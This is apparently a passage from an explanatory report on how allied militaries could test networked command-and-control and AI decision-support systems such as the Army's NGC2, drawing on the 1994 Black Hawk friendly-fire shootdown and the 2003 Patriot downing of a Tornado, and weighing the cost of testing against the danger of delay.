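NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 calls for an alliance-wide arrangement for testing AI, drawing on a network of test centers in member countries. The strategy states aims and does not require anyone to test a whole command network. The alliance's nearest equivalent to such a test is CWIX, an annual event in Poland where member countries connect their command systems and check that they can exchange data. Because CWIX mainly tests connections, it could reveal incompatible radios like those of 1994, but it is less likely to reveal that one country's controllers ignore another country's helicopters.

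The Army also opens its Fort Irwin event to allies, and its evaluators reported in early 2026 that NGC2 had combined data with multinational partners. GAO does not say which countries took part or whether their crews used the shared data to make decisions.

### Is this kind of testing practical?

The first difficulty is cost, because crewed tests use aircraft, ranges and weeks of people's time. But the Army asked for about $3.3 billion for NGC2 in fiscal year 2026 alone. Hegseth expected to save less than a tenth of that each year on the test office, which oversees every kind of weapon. Testing seven crews in simulators would cost far less than that saving.

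Testers will never be able to run every combination of conditions. But with ten conditions that can each be normal or unusual, six runs are enough to include every pair, and about a dozen to include every group of three. Beyond that, testers have to choose combinations by hazard. Using Leveson's method, they can start by listing what each person must know to avoid firing at a friend, then remove those pieces of information one at a time and together. They will still miss dangers that nobody has imagined. Asking the people who feel at risk helps find these dangers. In 1993, the Black Hawk pilots' complaints about radar lock-ons would have helped in this way.

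Simulation lets testers repeat rare and dangerous situations easily, and DOT&E accepts that live testing of every combat scenario "is simply not feasible". But a simulation contains only what its builders know. In a simulation built from the written rules in early 1994, controllers would have handed the Black Hawks over at the border, the zone controller would have known about them, and the operation would have passed the test. Testers need to watch real crews at work before they build the simulation, and then check its results against some live runs. This checking also needs funding, and the only two planning documents that DOT&E rejected in fiscal 2025 had too few resources for it.

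Frequent updates are harder to test, since no air force can assemble crews every time a company changes its software. The Army already scans the code of every NGC2 application for security problems before use, and it keeps scanning afterwards. Before use, it could also run each new version through a library of dangerous encounters, which would catch problems a code scan would miss, such as a version that scores friendly aircraft as more hostile. Crews would then need to return only when an update changes what people see or rely on, and at regular intervals in case small changes have added up.

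Monitoring in service can catch problems that the tests missed. Software could count how often two users' screens show different information about a friendly unit, or how often an unscheduled aircraft appears. It could also check whether people follow procedure. If the rules require a handover at a border, the log should show one for every aircraft that crossed. A log like that from 1994 would probably have shown almost none for helicopters. But monitoring only detects events that have already happened, so the first dangerous encounter it records may be fatal. It also requires someone to read the counts and have the authority to act on them.

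Secrecy between allies limits all of these methods. Countries may refuse to share their real codes, sensor data or rules of engagement, even for a test. Each country could score its own crews and tell the others only whether those crews understood the situation correctly. Testers could also replace a secret link with an open one that carries invented data, but this might hide the fault they are looking for. In 1994, a test with open radios would have concealed the Black Hawks' lack of cryptographic support. At least some runs therefore have to use the real links and restrictions.

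The strongest objection is that delay can also kill people. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll argued at the end of the Fort Irwin test that the greater danger was moving too slowly, because the side that finds and hits targets fastest wins. Commanders faced a similar choice in 2003, when they let a Patriot battery operate without its data link to protect nearby troops. That battery went on to shoot down the Tornado. If an old network is already causing mistakes, they will continue while the military waits for a perfect test of its replacement.

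Commanders could release the network in stages, giving units the shared map first and withholding attack recommendations until the network has passed the harder runs. Even the map can do harm if people take a blank area to mean that nobody is there, so before any release, testers should check that missing data shows up as missing. They need only leave one friendly flight out of the data and look at the screen.
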